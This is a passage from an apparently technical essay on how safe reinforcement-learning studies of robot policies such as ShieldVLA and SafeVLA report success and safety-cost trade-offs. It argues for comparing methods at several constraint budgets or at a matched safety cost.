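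VisionCBF has a lower cost than ShieldVLA on Safety-CHORES Nav, so ShieldVLA doesn't dominate it there. But VisionCBF's success rate is so low that an engineer would have little reason to use it. If a parked robot has no cost, running ShieldVLA in 85% of episodes and leaving the robot parked in the rest would match VisionCBF's cost with about 58% success overall. *SafeStage* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, warns that a policy may rarely violate rules because it seldom acts or because it fails before reaching the dangerous part of the task. Similarly, *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* reports that the CPQ algorithm had the fewest violations during training but never earned an acceptable reward.

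*ShieldVLA* counts an episode as successful only if the robot reaches the goal with no violations. The paper describes the model trained without safety constraints as an upper bound on task performance, yet by this measure that model succeeds in only 8% to 45% of episodes. The results don't include how often the robot reaches the goal regardless of violations, which a trade-off curve needs.

The paper may not use this definition throughout. An appendix defines success for the car as reaching the goal, with no mention of violations. The unconstrained model's 45% on Safety-CHORES Nav is suspiciously close to the 43% plain success rate that Zhang and colleagues reported for SPOC before fine-tuning.

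### Trade-offs inside the ShieldVLA paper

One experiment in *ShieldVLA* comes closer to a frontier than the paper's main results do. The critic normally learns from graded danger scores that a vision-language model assigns to camera images. The experiment replaces these scores with a signal for whether a collision occurred. On TurtleBot-Nav, the collision signal gave 31% success at a safety cost of 2.80, compared with 54% at 6.90 for the graded scores. On Franka-Reach, it gave 25% at 1.20, compared with 45% at 3.50. On Safety-CHORES Fetch, the collision signal instead gave higher success and higher cost, with 60% at 7.14 compared with 49% at 5.50.

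In these three environments, neither version is better on both axes, and the riskier one gains between 5.6 and 8.7 percentage points of safe success per extra unit of cost. The graded scores are better on both axes only on Safety-CHORES Nav, and the difference is small. The choice is less obvious than the paper suggests because the policies trained with graded scores exceed their budgets on TurtleBot-Nav and Franka-Reach. The collision signal's costs would be within both budgets, if the experiment kept them the same.

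The paper also varies the critic's safety threshold on Dubins-VL, using five values from 0 to 0.20. At 0.15, the car succeeded in 41% of episodes with a cost of 0.08, better on both measures than the main result, which used 0.20. The threshold can't explain all of that gap, because success at 0.20 was 37% in the threshold test but 32% in the main result.

The best evidence for a real shift comes from an experiment on TurtleBot-Nav that kept the critic but replaced ShieldVLA's switching rule with an ordinary adaptive penalty. The penalty version succeeded in 33% of episodes at a cost of 7.80, compared with 54% at 6.90 for the full method. The costs are fairly close, and with 200 test episodes each, the difference in success is more than four standard errors, too large for sampling error to explain. A different budget for the penalty version might still close some of the gap.

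### What one point can prove

If one algorithm's policy dominates a rival's, an engineer choosing between the two policies should take the dominant one, provided task success and safety violations are all that matter. A study needs only one run of each algorithm to suggest this.

Under one further assumption, the result would say much more. Write R_Q(c) for the highest success rate that any setting of Q can achieve at a cost of at most c. By definition, R_Q can't fall as c rises. Suppose P has cost c_P and success r_P, while the trained Q policy has cost c_Q and success r_Q. If P dominates and r_Q is the best that Q can do at its cost, then

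r_P ≥ r_Q = R_Q(c_Q) ≥ R_Q(c_P).

No setting of Q could then achieve higher task success than P at P's level of safety violations. The equality in the middle is the weak step, because a single run of Q can't rule out that Q would match P with another budget.

This equality often does not hold in training. In *Semi-gradient DICE*, the competing methods that had more safety violations under stricter limits might improve on both success and safety with a different limit, and so might CUP in *OmniPiano*. In *SafeDojo*, success ranged from 36% to 74% when only the starting weight was changed.

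SafeVLA's result on TurtleBot-Nav is a likely case. If it had the same budget as ShieldVLA, its cost of 14.6 was almost five times that budget. A stricter budget or longer training might lower the cost. Because success here is measured as a safe success rate, fewer violations could raise it too.

Even a perfect result at one safety cost doesn't show how a method performs at others. For example, ShieldVLA's 45% success rate at a safety cost of 3.50 on Franka-Reach doesn't show which method would be better if a cost of 10 were acceptable.

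A comparison at a single cost limit is even less conclusive when one algorithm has both higher reward and higher cost. The documentation of OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, compares algorithms at one preset limit and calls CPO and PPO with an adaptive multiplier "radical" and P3O and PCPO "conservative". P3O might look just as radical under a looser limit.

A point also depends on the training run and the test conditions. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) cautions that training runs with identical settings on its simulated racing tasks can diverge substantially. When *ShieldVLA* changed the colours and lighting on TurtleBot-Nav without retraining, ShieldVLA's cost rose by more than half, from 6.9 to 10.7, but stayed below SafeVLA's, which rose from 14.6 to 22.7.

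### The case for reporting one point

Computing time is the most practical reason to report a single point. Training one ShieldVLA policy in each of the five environments takes about 1,360 GPU-hours, of which the two household tasks account for 1,100. Three budgets with three runs each would take over 12,000 GPU-hours, not counting the retraining of any rival method. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that even ordinary reinforcement learning benchmarks often need a prohibitive amount of computation to run rigorously, and they call for other kinds of experiment alongside them.

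With a fixed amount of computing, testing more safety limits leaves fewer runs for each one, which makes each result less accurate. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* trains each method ten times and tests every policy on 1,000 episodes. For a method designed to satisfy hard constraints, those 10,000 episodes are probably more useful than results at looser limits that nobody would want to use.

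Sometimes there is no trade-off to plot as a curve. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* reports zero violations on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a valid safety filter, and returns at least as high as those of an ordinary unconstrained algorithm. If that result holds up, a single point is the whole frontier on those tasks, at least among the methods tested.

The strongest argument in principle for reporting a single point is that the application may fix the limit on safety violations. If safety beyond that limit adds nothing, as Ray and colleagues thought in 2019, all that matters is which algorithm performs best within it, and most of a curve describes policies that are either forbidden or more careful than necessary. Ji and colleagues present their results in a way that fits this view, dividing each cost by the limit and highlighting the policy with the highest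 reward among those that comply.

The argument is sound for a robot with a real safety requirement, but benchmark budgets are rarely based on such a requirement. Li and colleagues say that researchers typically adjust the budget to a task's difficulty so that the comparison stays informative. ShieldVLA's budgets for the two household tasks match SafeVLA's rule, which sets the budget at 20% of an earlier method's safety cost. Neither approach measures how much harm people would accept.

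Saturation also makes the budget a hard limit. If cost above the budget is unacceptable, ShieldVLA's policies for TurtleBot-Nav and Franka-Reach fail, because their costs are 6.90 and 3.50 against budgets of 3.0 and 2.0. A study that defends a single budget as a hard requirement can't consistently present a policy that exceeds it as the best result.

Spoor and colleagues recommend testing the Lagrangian methods they study at several budgets, arguing that one point on a frontier can't show how good an algorithm is. They also ask the designers of new benchmarks to publish measured frontiers and suitable budgets, so that later studies don't have to find them again. Their case is stronger than the case for a single point when a paper presents a new algorithm, because the algorithm is supposed to be useful to people with different limits. A single well-measured point is enough for a paper about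 one robot with one agreed limit.

### Three budgets and a matched cost

Researchers can learn most of what they need about a rival algorithm without a full sweep of safety budgets. Training a new algorithm and its strongest rival at three budgets, with five runs of each algorithm per budget, would take 30 runs per task, compared with 250 for one of Spoor and colleagues' curves. At 23 core-hours per run, as in their study, the 30 runs would take 690 core-hours. The researchers can then plot the safety violations measured in each run and compare the two algorithms at equal levels of violation, interpolating where necessary.

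The budgets should span the steep and flat parts of the curve. In 2020, *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* suggested training a policy without constraints, measuring its cost, and setting budgets at 25%, 50% and 75% of that cost. This adapts the budgets to each task but can leave strict budgets untested. On PointCircle, where the riskiest policies have a cost of around 200, the budgets would be 50, 100 and 150, all on the nearly flat part. Settings of 10%, 20% and 50%, like those in SafeVLA's budget test, would give 20, 40 and 100, which is better but still leaves most of the steep part untested. On a task like this, the lowest budget should be closer to 5.

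For models that need a lot of compute, researchers could run the extra budgets only in the environments that need the least. A ShieldVLA policy takes about 260 GPU-hours in total for the car, the TurtleBot and the Franka arm. If SafeVLA needs the same time, running both models once at each of two further budgets would take about 1,040 GPU-hours, which is less than one run of ShieldVLA across all five environments. The household tasks would still have one point each, but the extra runs would show whether SafeVLA can match ShieldVLA in any of the other three environments.

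If there is money for only one more run, it should go to the rival method. On TurtleBot-Nav, that would mean running SafeVLA with its safety cost brought down to about 6.9. If SafeVLA's success rate is still far below 54% at that level, a difference in safety budgets no longer explains ShieldVLA's lead.

Some methods can be tested at extra budgets with little extra work. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses a policy that takes a target return as an input, so it could test a second budget of 40 by changing the target without retraining the policy. *TraCeS* can't reuse its training this way because it learns from labels that mark whole episodes as acceptable or not, and a new threshold changes those labels.

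Researchers can also vary how they score finished runs. *SafeExplorer* measures how often a robot falls before its policy reaches a certain reward. Because the choice of reward level is partly arbitrary, the paper reports the result at seven levels for each environment. On a simulated four-legged Ant, its method reached the chosen level in all ten runs and no rival method reached it in any run, so moderate changes to the level would not affect the comparison. On the HalfCheetah, its method reached the level in only three runs, and the paper does not claim the fewest falls there. Reporting several levels shows whether a conclusion depends on the choice of level, but it doesn't trace a trade-off curve between success and safety.

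*Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025), a survey, recommends that studies report at least task success, violations, their severity, efficiency, variation between runs and how the researchers tuned their settings. This minimum doesn't include results at a second safety budget. Publishing the budget and achieved safety cost of every run would add very little work and let later researchers compare their own policies at the same safety cost.
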